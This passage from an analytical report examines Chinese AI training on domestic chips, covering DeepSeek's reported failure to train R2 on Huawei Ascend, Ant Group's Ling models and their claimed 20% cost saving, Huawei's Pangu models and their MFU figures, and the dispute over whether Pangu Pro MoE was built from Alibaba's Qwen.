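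A purported leaked transcript of a meeting between DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and investors suggests a smaller number. It began to circulate in July 2026, according to The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s fundraising meeting*. Digital Citizen's *DeepSeek CEO Says Huawei’s AI Hardware Can Replace NVIDIA Racks* reports that Liang said DeepSeek had computing power equal to about 20,000 H100s, much of it added in the previous two months. The chips on SemiAnalysis's list would equal about 27,600 H100s by 16-bit arithmetic speed, and DeepSeek would supposedly have had them more than a year earlier. Both accounts could be true if High-Flyer kept many of the chips for trading, or if Liang was measuring something else. The transcript may also be wrong or fake. China Money Network's *DeepSeek Pauses Funding Round After Viral Comments on US-China AI Competition*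 (2026) notes that Bloomberg hadn't confirmed the remarks and DeepSeek hadn't responded.

All of these totals are consistent with the claim that V3 was trained on 2,048 chips, because a lab can own 50,000 accelerators and use only a small fraction of them for one training run. But Zhao and colleagues write that their network design could have connected 16,384 chips and that "policy and regulatory constraints" kept the cluster to just over 2,000, which suggests that H800s, at least, were scarce.

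### The Financial Times report on R2

On 14 August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried and failed to train R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips. insideHPC's *DeepSeek Model Delay Forces Use of NVIDIA GPUs* (2025) quotes part of the article. Three sources told the newspaper that Chinese officials had encouraged DeepSeek to use Ascend instead of Nvidia after R1's release in January. The newspaper's sources also said that DeepSeek ran into "persistent technical issues" while training R2 on Ascend, so it used Nvidia chips for training and Huawei's for inference. *DeepSeek delays new AI model amid Huawei chip issues* (2025) reports that the Financial Times called these problems the main reason R2 missed its planned May launch.

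Huawei sent a team of engineers to DeepSeek's office, but DeepSeek still couldn't complete a successful training run on Ascend, according to unnamed sources cited in TrendForce's *DeepSeek R2 Model Launch Reportedly Delayed Amid Huawei Ascend Chip Hurdles*. TrendForce adds that the two companies were still working to make R2 run on Ascend for inference. DeepSeek had also worked closely with Nvidia to train earlier models, according to *DeepSeek made its upcoming 4.0 model available for performance testing*, an article on a later release, so the visit isn't in itself a sign of unusual trouble.

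The article's best-known technical claim came instead from industry sources, who told the Financial Times that Chinese chips lagged behind Nvidia's in stability, in the links between chips and in software, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*. They were giving an opinion about Chinese chips in general, and nothing in The Decoder's account suggests that they had seen the R2 run. The one named expert, Ritwik Gupta of the University of California, Berkeley, spoke of "growing pains" at Huawei and expected the company to overcome them.

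Dozens of outlets repeated the story, and some changed it. Reuters' one-sentence notice, *DeepSeek's launch of new AI model delayed by Huawei chip issues* (Mishra, 2025), credits the Financial Times. SiliconANGLE's *DeepSeek R2 model release reportedly held back by faulty Huawei chips* (2025) then attributed the three anonymous sources to Reuters, so a reader could easily think that two news organizations had confirmed the failure separately. Particle.news' *DeepSeek Delays R2 After Huawei Ascend Training Failures* presented general complaints about Chinese chips as the cause of the R2 failure. It also reported that DeepSeek had gone back to Nvidia H20s, a detail missing from the other accounts. DeepSeek may have had enough H20s for this (the 30,000 on SemiAnalysis's list would match about 4,500 H800s in peak arithmetic), but there is no good evidence that it used them for R2.

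SiliconANGLE also places the official pressure after Washington stopped H20 sales in April, rather than after R1's release in January. The January date fits a planned May launch much better. V3's pretraining took nearly eight weeks on familiar hardware, so DeepSeek could hardly have planned to launch in May if it turned to Ascend only in mid-April. Even a January start would have left it only about four months to move its software to a new platform, train the model and test it. A failure on that schedule may have been due as much to the lack of time as to the chips.

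### How such faults can stop or spoil a run

DeepSeek and Huawei have not published the cause of the R2 failure. The three general complaints describe real hazards of large training runs, and DeepSeek's papers on its Nvidia clusters show how these hazards work.

When a chip crashes or loses its connection, engineers replace the faulty machine and restart from the last saved copy of the model. An and colleagues saved a copy about every five minutes on the A100 cluster, so a crash lost only a few minutes of progress. If the hardware is so unstable that crashes come faster than the cluster can restart and save its work, the run makes no progress.

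Undetected faults can be worse. An and colleagues found chips that made calculation errors, and memory errors that the built-in correction missed. As a result, some models' error rose suddenly, and others never settled on a solution. A single faulty chip can cause this because the training program combines the results from all the chips when it adjusts the parameters. DeepSeek tested every machine weekly, checking each byte of the accelerators' memory and running large matrix multiplications, and withdrew the ones that failed. These faults were in Nvidia hardware, which DeepSeek knew well. A lab new to Ascend would need equivalent tests and enough experience to tell a bad chip from a bug in its own code.

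Slow links are more likely to make a run too expensive than to make it fail. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token's data has to travel to the chips that hold its chosen experts and back, in layer after layer. In V3, this communication took about as long as the calculations. DeepSeek wrote a scheduling method called DualPipe that works on one batch of tokens while another is in transit. It also limited each token to experts on at most four servers. If the links had been half as fast, communication would have taken twice as long as calculation. Even with perfect scheduling, the arithmetic units would have been idle half the time, and a 54-day run would have taken about 108 days.

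Ascend's links may not have been slower than the ones DeepSeek already had. On paper, the 910B's links are nearly as fast as the H800's, and the 910C's are almost twice as fast as the H800's. The industry sources may have been comparing Ascend with Nvidia chips that have full-speed links, or they may have meant connections between servers or speeds in practice.

Judging by how DeepSeek built V3, software was probably the largest obstacle for DeepSeek in particular. It had tuned V3's training code to Nvidia's hardware down to individual low-level instructions, none of which work on an Ascend chip. Its FP8 method was also of little use because the 910C doesn't support FP8 natively. Unless its engineers developed another 8-bit method, DeepSeek would have had to return to 16-bit numbers, doubling the data sent to the experts for each token.

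Weaker software can also spoil a run without stopping it. While building V3, DeepSeek found that the H800 kept only about 14 bits of precision when adding up long series of 8-bit products. In one test this caused errors of nearly 2%. The engineers fixed this by regularly moving the partial sums to another part of the chip that adds more precisely. Before using the method for V3, they trained two smaller models on about a trillion tokens each and checked that the prediction error stayed within 0.25% of a 16-bit run. This kind of work is slow even with mature tools. In 2024, An and colleagues wrote that specialized AI chips, including Ascend, still needed better software to match Nvidia's.

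### How well the story holds up

There were other explanations for the delay. Reuters had reported in June that Liang was dissatisfied with R2's performance, which could have delayed the model whatever chips it ran on. KrASIA's *DeepSeek delays R2 launch over chip woes* (2025) adds that labeling the training data took longer than planned. According to TrendForce, the Chinese outlet Mydrivers blamed poor domestic data and a severe shortage of high-end chips. Mydrivers is hard to trust here, since it also claims that DeepSeek built R1 from OpenAI's own training data. But a chip shortage would fit the Financial Times story, since a lab short of Nvidia chips would have reason to try Ascend even without official encouragement.

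The Information, an American technology news site, gives the Financial Times account some support. Liu and Osawa's *DeepSeek Opts for Huawei Chips to Train Some Models* cites three people who said DeepSeek had decided, under government pressure, to train smaller models on Huawei's chips while keeping Nvidia for its largest. The two reports may share sources. If they don't, they are fairly consistent with DeepSeek having tried Ascend on an important model, failed, and then used the chips for less demanding work. In December 2025 The Information cited six people who said DeepSeek was developing its next major model on several thousand smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips. If that is true, the lab still preferred Nvidia for large-scale training, despite considerable legal risk.

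The claim about inference has stronger evidence, at least about what the hardware can do. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* reports detailed speeds for R1 on 910C cards, so Ascend could run DeepSeek's models by June 2025. But the paper describes DeepSeek's own service as running on H800s, in groups of 32 chips for processing prompts and 144 for generating answers. It doesn't establish that DeepSeek had moved its own users to Ascend.

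DeepSeek probably made a serious attempt to train on Ascend in the first half of 2025 and gave up on it for R2. The account is specific, comes from several people, and is consistent with DeepSeek's reported behavior afterwards. But it reveals much less about Ascend than many retellings suggest, because it doesn't establish which generation of chip DeepSeek used, how many chips it used, or how far the run got before it failed.

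It is also unclear which stage of training failed. DeepSeek made R1 by post-training V3, and if R2 followed the same plan, the failed "training run" may have been reinforcement learning rather than pretraining. Reinforcement learning would need less computation but be more complicated, since the cluster has to alternate between generating answers and updating the model. The episode is good evidence that one very capable lab couldn't get Ascend working for one project in a few months, but it doesn't show that pretraining a large model on Ascend was impossible.

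DeepSeek never released a model named R2. A week after the Financial Times article, it released V3.1, which *China’s DeepSeek quietly releases an open-source rival to GPT-5* (Goldman, 2025) described as optimized for Chinese chips. V3.1 built on an earlier version of V3 and added a reasoning mode, so one model could do the jobs of both V3 and R1. DeepSeek said V3.1's number format, UE8M0 FP8, was meant for Chinese chips that would be released soon.

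Some readers took this to mean that DeepSeek had trained V3.1 on Chinese chips, but even the 910C lacked native FP8. DeepSeek almost certainly used Nvidia chips for any 8-bit training and chose the UE8M0 format so that the finished model would run well on later hardware. UE8M0 has eight bits for an exponent and none for a sign or a fraction, so it can only represent powers of two. That makes it useless for the model's parameters but convenient for the scaling factors that small blocks of 8-bit numbers share.

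Work intended for R2 may have gone into V3.1 or V4. Liu reported in *DeepSeek's New AI Model Will Be a Victory for Huawei* that V4, the 2026 model, would run on Huawei's newest chips. DeepSeek has released neither R2 nor a technical report on it, so outsiders have no token count, cluster size or running time to check the Financial Times account against.

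## Ant Group's Ling models on mixed hardware

In March 2025, Bloomberg reported that Ant Group, the Hangzhou-based Alibaba affiliate that runs the payment app Alipay, had used Chinese chips to develop training methods that would cut costs by 20%. Retellings often merge Bloomberg's anonymous sources with Ant's technical paper. The anonymous sources told Bloomberg who had made the chips, and the detailed cost figures come from the paper, which lists the hardware without naming any maker.

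### Two accounts of the same models

*Jack Ma-backed Ant touts AI breakthrough on Chinese chips* (Chen, 2025), a Bloomberg article, cites unnamed people who said Ant had trained mixture-of-experts models on domestic chips, including some from Alibaba and Huawei. They said the results were similar to those from Nvidia chips such as the H800. One said Ant still used Nvidia but relied mostly on alternatives for its latest models, including chips from the American company AMD. Although the headline says Ant "touts" the breakthrough, these claims came only from the unnamed people, and Ant declined to comment.

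*Every FLOP Counts* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), Ant's paper, had come out earlier that month. It describes Ling-Lite, which has 16.8 billion parameters (2.75 billion active), and Ling-Plus, which has 290 billion (28.8 billion active). Ant pretrained Ling-Plus on 9 trillion tokens, which takes about 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations, a little under half as many as DeepSeek V3 took. In Ant's own tests, Ling-Plus was roughly level with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B and behind V3, so it was a large model but not one of the best of its time.

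The paper's subtitle describes training "without premium GPUs", and the introduction gives the H100 and H800 as examples of premium GPUs. Ant lists its own hardware as five devices, labeled A to E in descending order of availability. The last two columns of the table below are a calculation and a guess based on Ant's figures.

| Device | Peak (TFLOPS) | Memory (GB) | FP8 | Yuan per hour | Yuan per 100 TFLOPS of peak, per hour | Closest match |
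|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 370 | 64 | no | 7 | 1.89 | Huawei Ascend 910B |
| B | 120 | 96 | no | 4.5 | 3.75 | uncertain, possibly an Alibaba chip |
| C | 312 | 80 | no | 10 | 3.21 | Nvidia A100 or A800 |
| D | 989 | 80 | yes | 27.5 | 2.78 | Nvidia H100 or H800 |
| E | 147 | 96 | yes | 5.64 | 3.84 | Nvidia H20 |

The matches for C, D and E are close to certain, since their speed and memory agree almost exactly with Nvidia's specifications. Device A is very probably a 910B. Its memory matches, and its speed is within 2% of the 376 TFLOPS that CSET's formula gives for a 24-core version. It is too fast to be the original Ascend 910, which CSET found reached 320 TFLOPS at most. Device B has the same 96 GB as Alibaba's Zhenwu 810E, but its 120 TFLOPS is well below the 200 or so that trade-press figures imply for that chip, so either B is a different chip or the trade-press estimate is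 too high.

On this reading, Ant's most plentiful accelerator in early 2025 was a Huawei chip, which fits what Bloomberg's sources said, and at least three of the five devices came from Nvidia. AMD is harder to match to a device on the list, but the person who mentioned it was talking about Ant's "latest models", which may have been newer than Ling-Plus.

Ant says it pretrained Ling-Plus "across five distinct hardware configurations" but doesn't break the 9 trillion tokens down by device, so Device A could have handled most of the run or a small part of it. Ant's account is good evidence that it pretrained Ling-Plus on mixed hardware, probably including Ascend, but doesn't indicate whether it could have used Ascend alone.

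The paper gives some support to the claim about H800-like results. Ant compares versions of Ling-Plus "using" device A and device D on 22 benchmarks. The device A version scored higher on 12 and lower on 9, and they tied on one. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, device A scored 82.33 and device D 82.52. The biggest gap, 33% against 27% on a mathematics competition, is two problems out of 30. But it isn't clear what "using" covers. Ant is unlikely to have pretrained a 290-billion-parameter model from scratch twice just to compare chips, so the two versions may share most of their pretraining and differ only in a later stage.

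### The 20% saving

Ant estimates that training Ling-Plus on 1 trillion tokens costs 6.35 million yuan on device D and 5.08 million on "a lower-specification hardware system":

*saving per trillion tokens = 6.35 − 5.08 = 1.27 million yuan, or 20%*

*saving over 9 trillion tokens = 9 × 1.27 ≈ 11.4 million yuan, or about $1.6 million*

The full training run would cost about 57 million yuan on device D and 46 million on the cheaper system. The actual run used all five configurations, including device D, so Ant didn't necessarily save the difference. The estimate covers only computing, not the cost of the engineers who spent months making the software work on several platforms.

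The 20% saving depends heavily on the hourly prices. Ant calls them "fair cost", which could mean market rents, internal charges or purchase prices spread over a chip's lifetime. At 27.5 yuan an hour, 6.35 million yuan buys about 231,000 hours on device D. If the price were 22 yuan, the two systems would cost the same. DeepSeek assumed $2 an hour for an H800, or about 14.4 yuan, when it estimated V3's training cost. At that rate, the same training on device D would cost 3.3 million yuan, and the lower-specification system would be about 50% more expensive, unless its prices fell too. Ant writes that premium chips were scarce and that its own services needed them at busy times, so much of the 20% may reflect that scarcity.

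It also matters how well Ant used device D. Dividing the arithmetic for a trillion tokens by the hours gives a speed per chip:

*6 × 28.8 billion × 1 trillion ≈ 1.73 × 10²³ operations*

*1.73 × 10²³ ÷ (231,000 × 3,600 seconds) ≈ 208 TFLOPS, an MFU of about 21%*

DeepSeek got 343 TFLOPS from each H800 by the same formula. At that speed and Ant's price, a trillion tokens would have cost about 3.8 million yuan, well below the cost of the supposedly cheaper option. The comparison isn't entirely fair to Ant, because DeepSeek trained mainly in FP8 and designed its whole model around the H800. Still, the 20% saving is measured against a fairly inefficient Nvidia run.

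Ant doesn't say which devices made up the lower-specification system, so its figures can't be taken as a comparison of Chinese chips with Nvidia's. By the calculation above, training on a trillion tokens for 5.08 million yuan would have required an MFU of about 18% on device A, 35% on B, 30% on C or 36% on E. All of these are possible, and C and E are almost certainly Nvidia chips. Device A is the most likely source of the saving, since it is the only one that offers cheaper peak arithmetic than D. But the published figures would fit a comparison of H800s and A100s equally well.

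### Moving a run between makers' chips

The more lasting part of Ant's work is its account of how to move a training run from one company's chips to another's. In principle, engineers only need to copy a checkpoint to the new cluster, load it and continue with the next batch of text. A checkpoint is a set of files that holds the model's parameters and the optimizer's running averages, which help set the size of each adjustment to the parameters.

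The training code has to run on both clusters, so Ant added a software layer called DLRover, which starts whichever training framework suits the hardware, including the Nvidia-oriented Megatron-LM and a chip vendor's own adaptation of Megatron. Engineers can then describe a model in terms of standard operations, such as attention or matrix multiplication, and leave each vendor's library to carry them out. *Every FLOP Counts* reports that, on some platforms, these libraries lacked, or handled inconsistently, the routines that mixture-of-experts models need to run many small expert matrix multiplications together, sort tokens by expert and exchange tokens among all the chips.

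Even when every routine exists on both chips, they rarely produce identical numbers, because chips round after each addition and different chips add in different orders. Suppose a chip keeps four significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total then rounds to 1,001. One such difference is harmless, but a training run repeats these sums an enormous number of times, and each step starts from the result of the last, so the differences can accumulate.

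Before starting large-scale training, Ant checked that basic calculations and communication between chips matched across platforms, apart from small rounding errors. Once training began, the loss (the model's prediction error) still fell differently on the new platform, so the engineers compared the frameworks piece by piece. They started with the forward pass through attention, the experts and the router, and found discrepancies in how the frameworks split matrices across chips and calculated the auxiliary loss, a penalty that discourages the router from overusing a few experts. They also corrected some communication errors. Once the forward pass matched, they checked the backward pass and found mistakes in the gradients, the signals that determine how to adjust each parameter, especially in the router.

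Ant's example of a repaired loss curve comes from device A, running the vendor's version of Megatron. If A is the 910B, this is a rare first-hand account of what went wrong in training on Ascend at scale, and most of the problems were in software. Several were ordinary bugs that passed tests of individual operations and did visible damage only after many training steps. DeepSeek's engineers could well have hit similar bugs a few months later, but no evidence links their failure to these ones.

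### Spikes, faults and uneven machines

Ant reports that both hardware problems and seemingly minor changes to the model's structure could destabilize training. Its engineers saw loss spikes (sudden jumps in the prediction error), loss divergence, where the model stops improving, and uneven use of the experts. Narrow spikes, which last a few steps, do little harm, but wide ones can push benchmark scores down toward random guessing and upset the balance among experts. Ant found that this imbalance tends to grow once it starts.

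Some spikes came from an unlucky combination of training text and optimizer state, and others from malfunctioning accelerators or slow machines. In either case, Ant's system discards the update, saves the batch of text and retries the step. If the spike returns, the system lowers the learning rate, which limits how far the parameters can move in that step. It also adds the skipped text to later batches at random so the model still trains on it. Ant rescaled the weights of the output layer and penalized extreme values in the router to prevent divergence. Ant reports that with these measures the large model trained without divergence or wide spikes, though it doubts that anyone can eliminate spikes completely.

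When a training run moves to another cluster, it needs its latest checkpoint there. Ant built a storage system that uses the solid-state drives already in the training servers. In a test with 512 accelerators, it saved a checkpoint in 90 seconds, compared with 240 seconds for a conventional file system. Another program, Babel, copies checkpoints and training data between clusters. It cut the time needed to list 190 million files from over six hours to about ten minutes. Without tools like these, delays would have cancelled out much of the advantage of switching to whichever cluster was free.

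Ant also adopted a method called EDiT for clusters whose machines run at different speeds. EDiT lets groups of chips train separately for a while and then combines their parameters layer by layer, so that every chip doesn't have to wait for the slowest at each step. If the groups synchronize at fixed time intervals, faster machines complete more steps between synchronizations. The method also leaves out any group whose parameter changes look abnormal. Ant gives the maximum benefit as 66.1%, but describes it in one place as a gain in speed and in another as a reduction in training time. The test data support the gain in speed, which would cut training time by only about 40%.

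### Ling-1T and the return to Hopper

Ant's next major family, Ling 2.0, appeared in October 2025. *Every Activation Boosted* (Li, Liu et al., 2025) describes three models. The largest, Ling-1T, has a trillion parameters, of which 51 billion are active. Ant pretrained the family on 20 trillion tokens. For Ling-1T, this comes to about 6.1 × 10²⁴ operations, almost four times as many as for Ling-Plus.

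Ant measured Ling-1T's training efficiency on 2,016 Nvidia Hopper GPUs and raised the MFU from 16.9% to 31.4%. The largest gain came from dividing the model's uneven layers more evenly among the chips, so that fewer sat idle. Ant doesn't say which Hopper chips it used, and they differ greatly in speed. If 2,016 chips did the whole run at the final MFU, and Ant calculated MFU against their 16-bit peak speed, the run would have taken about 113 days on H800s and two years on H20s. Ant must therefore have used chips faster than H20s or a much larger cluster for the full run.

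Ant describes Hopper as its "standard" hardware and says it "occasionally" needed to train on other GPUs. It calls these only "non-Hopper", which could mean an A100 or an Ascend. As a check, Ant trained the 103-billion-parameter Ling-flash-2.0 on both Hopper and non-Hopper GPUs. The difference in loss fluctuated around zero, with an average within one part in a thousand. The work to align training across the two kinds of hardware evidently succeeded, but the test doesn't show how much of any released model was trained on non-Hopper chips.

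The number format suggests that Ant did little of the Ling 2.0 training on anything other than Nvidia's Hopper chips. Ant says it trained all the Ling 2.0 models entirely in FP8, an 8-bit format. Of the five devices it listed in March, only D and E supported FP8, and both are almost certainly Hopper chips. Any training on the other three would have needed 16-bit numbers or some substitute for FP8, which is hard to reconcile with Ant's claim.

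Ant kept the methods of its first paper but apparently changed the balance of hardware. *Every Activation Boosted* says the team handled loss spikes as before and continued to compare results across platforms. The team also cut the time to save a Ling-1T checkpoint from 269 seconds to 30 and saved one every 48 minutes, so a crash would erase about 24 minutes of work on average. In March, Ant had advertised training without premium GPUs, but by October it was describing a trillion-parameter model on Hopper GPUs. Ant doesn't explain the change. FP8 is one plausible reason, since Ant credits it with raising Ling-1T's MFU by about 15%.

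Evidence on Ring-1T, a reasoning model that Ant made by post-training Ling-1T, also points to Nvidia hardware. In *Every Step Evolves*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2025) describe a reinforcement-learning system for "thousands of GPUs" that relies on CUDA and on NCCL, Nvidia's library for communication between chips. Much of their work dealt with small numerical mismatches between the software that generated answers and the software that trained the model on them, so such mismatches can arise even when all the chips come from one maker.

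In February 2026, Ant Group announced Ling-2.5-1T and Ring-2.5-1T, which it called an evolution of the Ling 2.0 series. Ling-3.0-flash is much smaller, with 124 billion parameters, 5.1 billion of them active, according to TechNode's *Ant Group launches finance-tuned Ling model, plans to open-source it next week* (2026). Its successor, Ling-3.1-flash, has 560 billion parameters, about 25 billion of them active, according to TechNode's *Ant Group launches Ling-3.1-flash with 560 billion parameters* (2026). In November Ant added Ling-3.2-flash, which also has 560 billion parameters and accepts images and video, and then Ling-3.2-air.

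These sizes don't show which chips Ant used. Training Ling-3.1-flash on 20 trillion tokens would take about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, slightly fewer than V3. Ant also had more domestic options than in 2025. Huawei's 950 generation supports FP8, and Alibaba was training its next Qwen model on in-house chips, according to Global Times' *Alibaba says next-gen Qwen trained on in-house chips* (2026). But these options aren't evidence that Ant used domestic chips, and Ant's October 2025 description of Hopper as standard may not apply to models released a year later.

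## Huawei's Pangu models on Huawei's own chips

Ant probably used Ascend chips for part of one model, alongside four other kinds of device. Huawei has a stronger reason to pretrain on Ascend alone, because each successful run helps it sell the chips. In 2025 its Pangu team published detailed accounts of two models that it said it had trained this way.

*Pangu Ultra* (2025) describes a dense model, in which every token passes through all the parameters. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) describes a mixture-of-experts model slightly larger than DeepSeek V3. In the table, AIME 2024 is a mathematics competition, GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

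| | Pangu Ultra | Pangu Ultra MoE |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 135 billion, all active | 718 billion, 39 billion active |
| Ascend chips | 8,192 | about 6,000 |
| MFU before optimization | 43% | 18.9% (on about 4,000 chips) |
| MFU after optimization | 52% | 30.0% |
| AIME 2024 (DeepSeek R1: 79.8) | 80.8 | 81.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (R1: 71.5) | 74.2 | 75.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (R1: 65.9) | 66.5 | 64.3 |

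Huawei reports that both models performed about as well as R1. Some of its other scores look odd. On RACE-High, a reading test, Huawei gives 97 for the pretrained version of Pangu Ultra and 51 for V3. A gap that wide probably comes from how Huawei posed the questions, or from similar questions in the training data.

### The dense model

Huawei pretrained Pangu Ultra on 13.2 trillion tokens, which required about 1.07 × 10²⁵ operations, more than three times as many as DeepSeek-V3. The chips had 64 GB of memory and were installed eight to a server, which matches the 910B. If each had a peak of 376 TFLOPS, the run would have taken about 77 days at an MFU of 52%.

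Much of the engineering went into keeping chips from waiting for one another. Huawei divided the model's 94 layers into eight stages on different chips, like an assembly line. At the start of each training step the later stages have nothing to do, and at the end the earlier ones have finished:

*idle share = (stages − 1) ÷ (stages − 1 + number of small batches)*

With eight stages and 16 small batches, the idle share is 7 ÷ 23, or about 30%. Huawei then gave each chip six short stretches of layers instead of one long one, so that work reached the last chip sooner. This reduces the idle share as much as using six times as many batches would, to 7 ÷ 103, or 6.8%. With that and some load balancing, MFU reached 43%. Combining small operations into larger ones, and sending data while the chips were still multiplying matrices, raised it to 52%.

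Huawei also reports that the run had no loss spikes. Very deep models are prone to them because small fluctuations can grow from layer to layer. To prevent them, the team rescaled the numbers before and after each block of calculations and gave the deeper model smaller initial parameter values. In a trial on a 13-billion-parameter model, the usual design produced spikes and Huawei's didn't.

### Choosing the MoE model's shape by simulation

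A model's shape includes its number of layers, its width (how many numbers represent each token inside the model) and its number of experts. Testing many shapes at full size would have taken far too much computing power, so Huawei first trained small models, with about 20 billion parameters, to settle the design of the experts. Going from 64 or 128 experts to 256 clearly lowered the prediction error, but going to 512 lowered it only a little more.

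The team then listed about 10,000 possible shapes with roughly 700 billion parameters and simulated each on the 910B. The simulator estimated the time for every calculation, memory transfer and exchange between chips, then added these up for different ways of dividing the model among the chips. In the actual run on about 6,000 chips, a training step took 17.2 seconds, compared with 15.5 in a simulation Huawei ran afterward. A smaller test on 128 chips was also about 10% slower than predicted. An error of that size matters little for ranking shapes if it is similar for all of them.

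The winning design had 61 layers, a width of 7,680 and 256 experts. In the simulation it trained nearly 15% faster than an otherwise identical model with 66 layers. Huawei's explanation is that Ascend's arithmetic is fast relative to its memory and links, and a wider model does more arithmetic for each byte it moves. (China Telecom later chose a wider, shallower model too.) The dimensions also had to suit the cube units, which multiply blocks of 16 by 16 numbers, so Huawei preferred multiples of 256.

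The search compared speed, though, so it couldn't show which of the 10,000 models would learn best. It also ended up close to V3, a design already known to work. V3 has 61 layers, 256 experts and a width of 7,168, and Huawei's model is essentially V3 made 7% wider for Ascend.

### Hiding communication and saving memory

Sending a token separately to each of its eight experts could move the same data over the slow links between servers eight times. Huawei spread the experts over groups of four servers, sent one copy of each token to each of the other three servers in the group, and used the fast links inside each server to deliver it to the chips that needed it.

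To hide the remaining delay, Huawei overlapped one batch's forward pass with another's backward pass, much as DeepSeek's DualPipe does. It rejected DualPipe because that method needs twice as much memory for the parameters. In the backward pass, the chips first calculated the results that the previous layer needed, and delayed calculating how to adjust the experts' parameters until they would otherwise have been idle. Huawei says these methods hid 95% of the communication.

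Huawei saved memory much as Moonshot did with Kimi K2, by recalculating some intermediate results and moving others to the servers' ordinary memory. It recalculated only the results that used a lot of memory but took little time to compute, rather than whole layers.

The memory changes raised MFU by 15.8%, and overlapping communication brought the total gain to 28.6%. The servers' CPUs, which issue instructions to the accelerators, had been too slow to keep them busy, and fixing this brought the total gain to 49.2%. Combining more operations raised it to 58.7%.

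### Why the dense model has a higher MFU

In a dense model, every chip performs large, predictable matrix multiplications, which suit the cube units. An MoE model loses time moving tokens between chips, and each expert multiplies smaller matrices. If one expert receives more tokens than the others, the chips that hold the other experts wait for it. Huawei reduced this waiting by predicting which experts would be busy and moving them between chips, which improved MFU by about 10%.

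Pangu Ultra MoE stores more than five times as many parameters as Pangu Ultra but needs 71% fewer operations per token (234 billion against 810 billion). It therefore has less computation to overlap with communication and more parameters to keep in memory. A lower MFU can still be worthwhile because each token needs so much less arithmetic.

### Checking the 30%

Huawei reports that the 6,000 or so chips processed 1.46 million tokens per second in training. At that speed a trillion tokens take about eight days. The figure also allows a check on the MFU:

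*6 × 39 billion × 1.46 million ≈ 3.4 × 10¹⁷ operations per second*

*3.4 × 10¹⁷ ÷ 6,000 ≈ 57 TFLOPS per chip*

*57 ÷ 376 ≈ 15%*

That is half the MFU Huawei claims. Including attention computation in the same proportion as in V3 raises the calculated figure to 17%, and even using the 280 TFLOPS peak of the slowest 910B would give only 23%. Huawei may have divided by a lower peak or counted operations that the formula leaves out. The evidence is stronger for the improvement Huawei reports than for its claimed MFU. The earlier speed, 0.61 million tokens per second on about 4,000 chips, works out to 36 TFLOPS per chip, so the gain was about 60%, as Huawei says.

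Tokens per second can be compared without relying on disputed peak figures. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s processed about 3.2 million tokens per second when pretraining V3, which has nearly as many active parameters as Huawei's model. Huawei used about three times as many chips and got less than half the speed. Each H800 therefore processed about as many tokens as six Ascends, although its 16-bit peak is only 2.6 times as high. DeepSeek's use of 8-bit arithmetic explains part of the difference. Later Ascend software narrowed the gap, and a 2026 project on the 910C reported 34.22% MFU for post-training DeepSeek V4.

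### How much a vendor's demonstration proves

The papers are detailed enough that they are unlikely to be wholly invented. For instance, dividing Pangu Ultra's batch of 2,048 texts among 128 copies of the model gives each copy its 16 small batches, and 128 copies on 64 chips each use exactly 8,192 chips. Some of the weights are also public. 昇腾社区's *openPangu-Ultra-MoE-718B-V1.1今日正式开源,部署指南来啦!* (2025), a post on Huawei's developer site, announced the release of an updated 718-billion-parameter model in October 2025. Anyone with 32 suitable Ascend cards can test how good the model is, but the weights contain no record of the chips used to train it.

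Huawei is also an unusual user of Ascend because it designs the chips and writes the compiler, the communication library and much of the training software. When a run failed, the training team had colleagues who could fix the cause. In the same half-year, DeepSeek reportedly gave up on training R2 on Ascend despite help from a visiting team of Huawei engineers. Pangu is therefore good evidence that a cluster of 910Bs could pretrain a large model, but weak evidence that a customer could have done it in a reasonable time in 2025.

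### The dispute over Pangu Pro MoE

On 30 June 2025 Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, a smaller model with 72 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active. A group calling itself HonestAGI soon accused Huawei of building it from Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 14B. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) alleged "upcycling", or copying a smaller dense model's parameters into a larger MoE model and continuing to train it.

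Their test used the four parameter matrices that handle attention in each layer. For each matrix, they calculated the standard deviation, or how widely its numbers are spread, and plotted it from the first layer to the last. They measured how closely the curves of two models matched. Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen-2.5 14B had an average correlation of 0.927, while most pairs of models fell between 0.3 and 0.7. Models known to share an origin also had similar curves, including a Qwen MoE model that Alibaba had openly upcycled.

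The method seems sound in general. Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, tested it on a benchmark of related and unrelated models and found it 99.6% accurate. But they point out that it produces a similarity score, not the probability of such a match arising by chance. It also reduces a matrix of millions of numbers to a single number. Yoon and colleagues found correlations as high as 0.9 within the Qwen family, so a similar design and training recipe might account for some of the match.

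Zhang (2025) reports on the business site TMTPost that the accusers also found an Alibaba copyright notice for "The Qwen team" in Huawei's published code. The notice is good evidence that Huawei reused code, which open-source licenses generally allow, but not that it reused parameters. Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* reports that Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab acknowledged drawing on other open-source code.

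Huawei's lab denied the main charge, saying the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025), a Reuters story in The Star. Reuters reports that the lab also called the model the first large-scale model built entirely on Ascend, which is hard to reconcile with Huawei's earlier paper on Pangu Ultra.

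A second accusation came from an anonymous post. ETO's *China's AI Action Plan* (2025), a digest of Chinese technology news, describes the source as a former employee who said Pangu had reused elements of Qwen. Readers had no way to confirm the person's identity or account.

None of this settled the dispute. The Decoder reported that HonestAGI's analysis had disappeared from GitHub, but its disappearance neither confirms nor refutes it. Early checkpoints would be much better evidence than a denial because they would show whether the model began with random parameters. A year after the dispute began, DIGITIMES's *Huawei's PanguLM comeback hinges on Richard Yu after credibility hit* (2026) still described the damage. DIGITIMES had also reported in March 2026 that the departure of Pangu's lead had revived the controversy.

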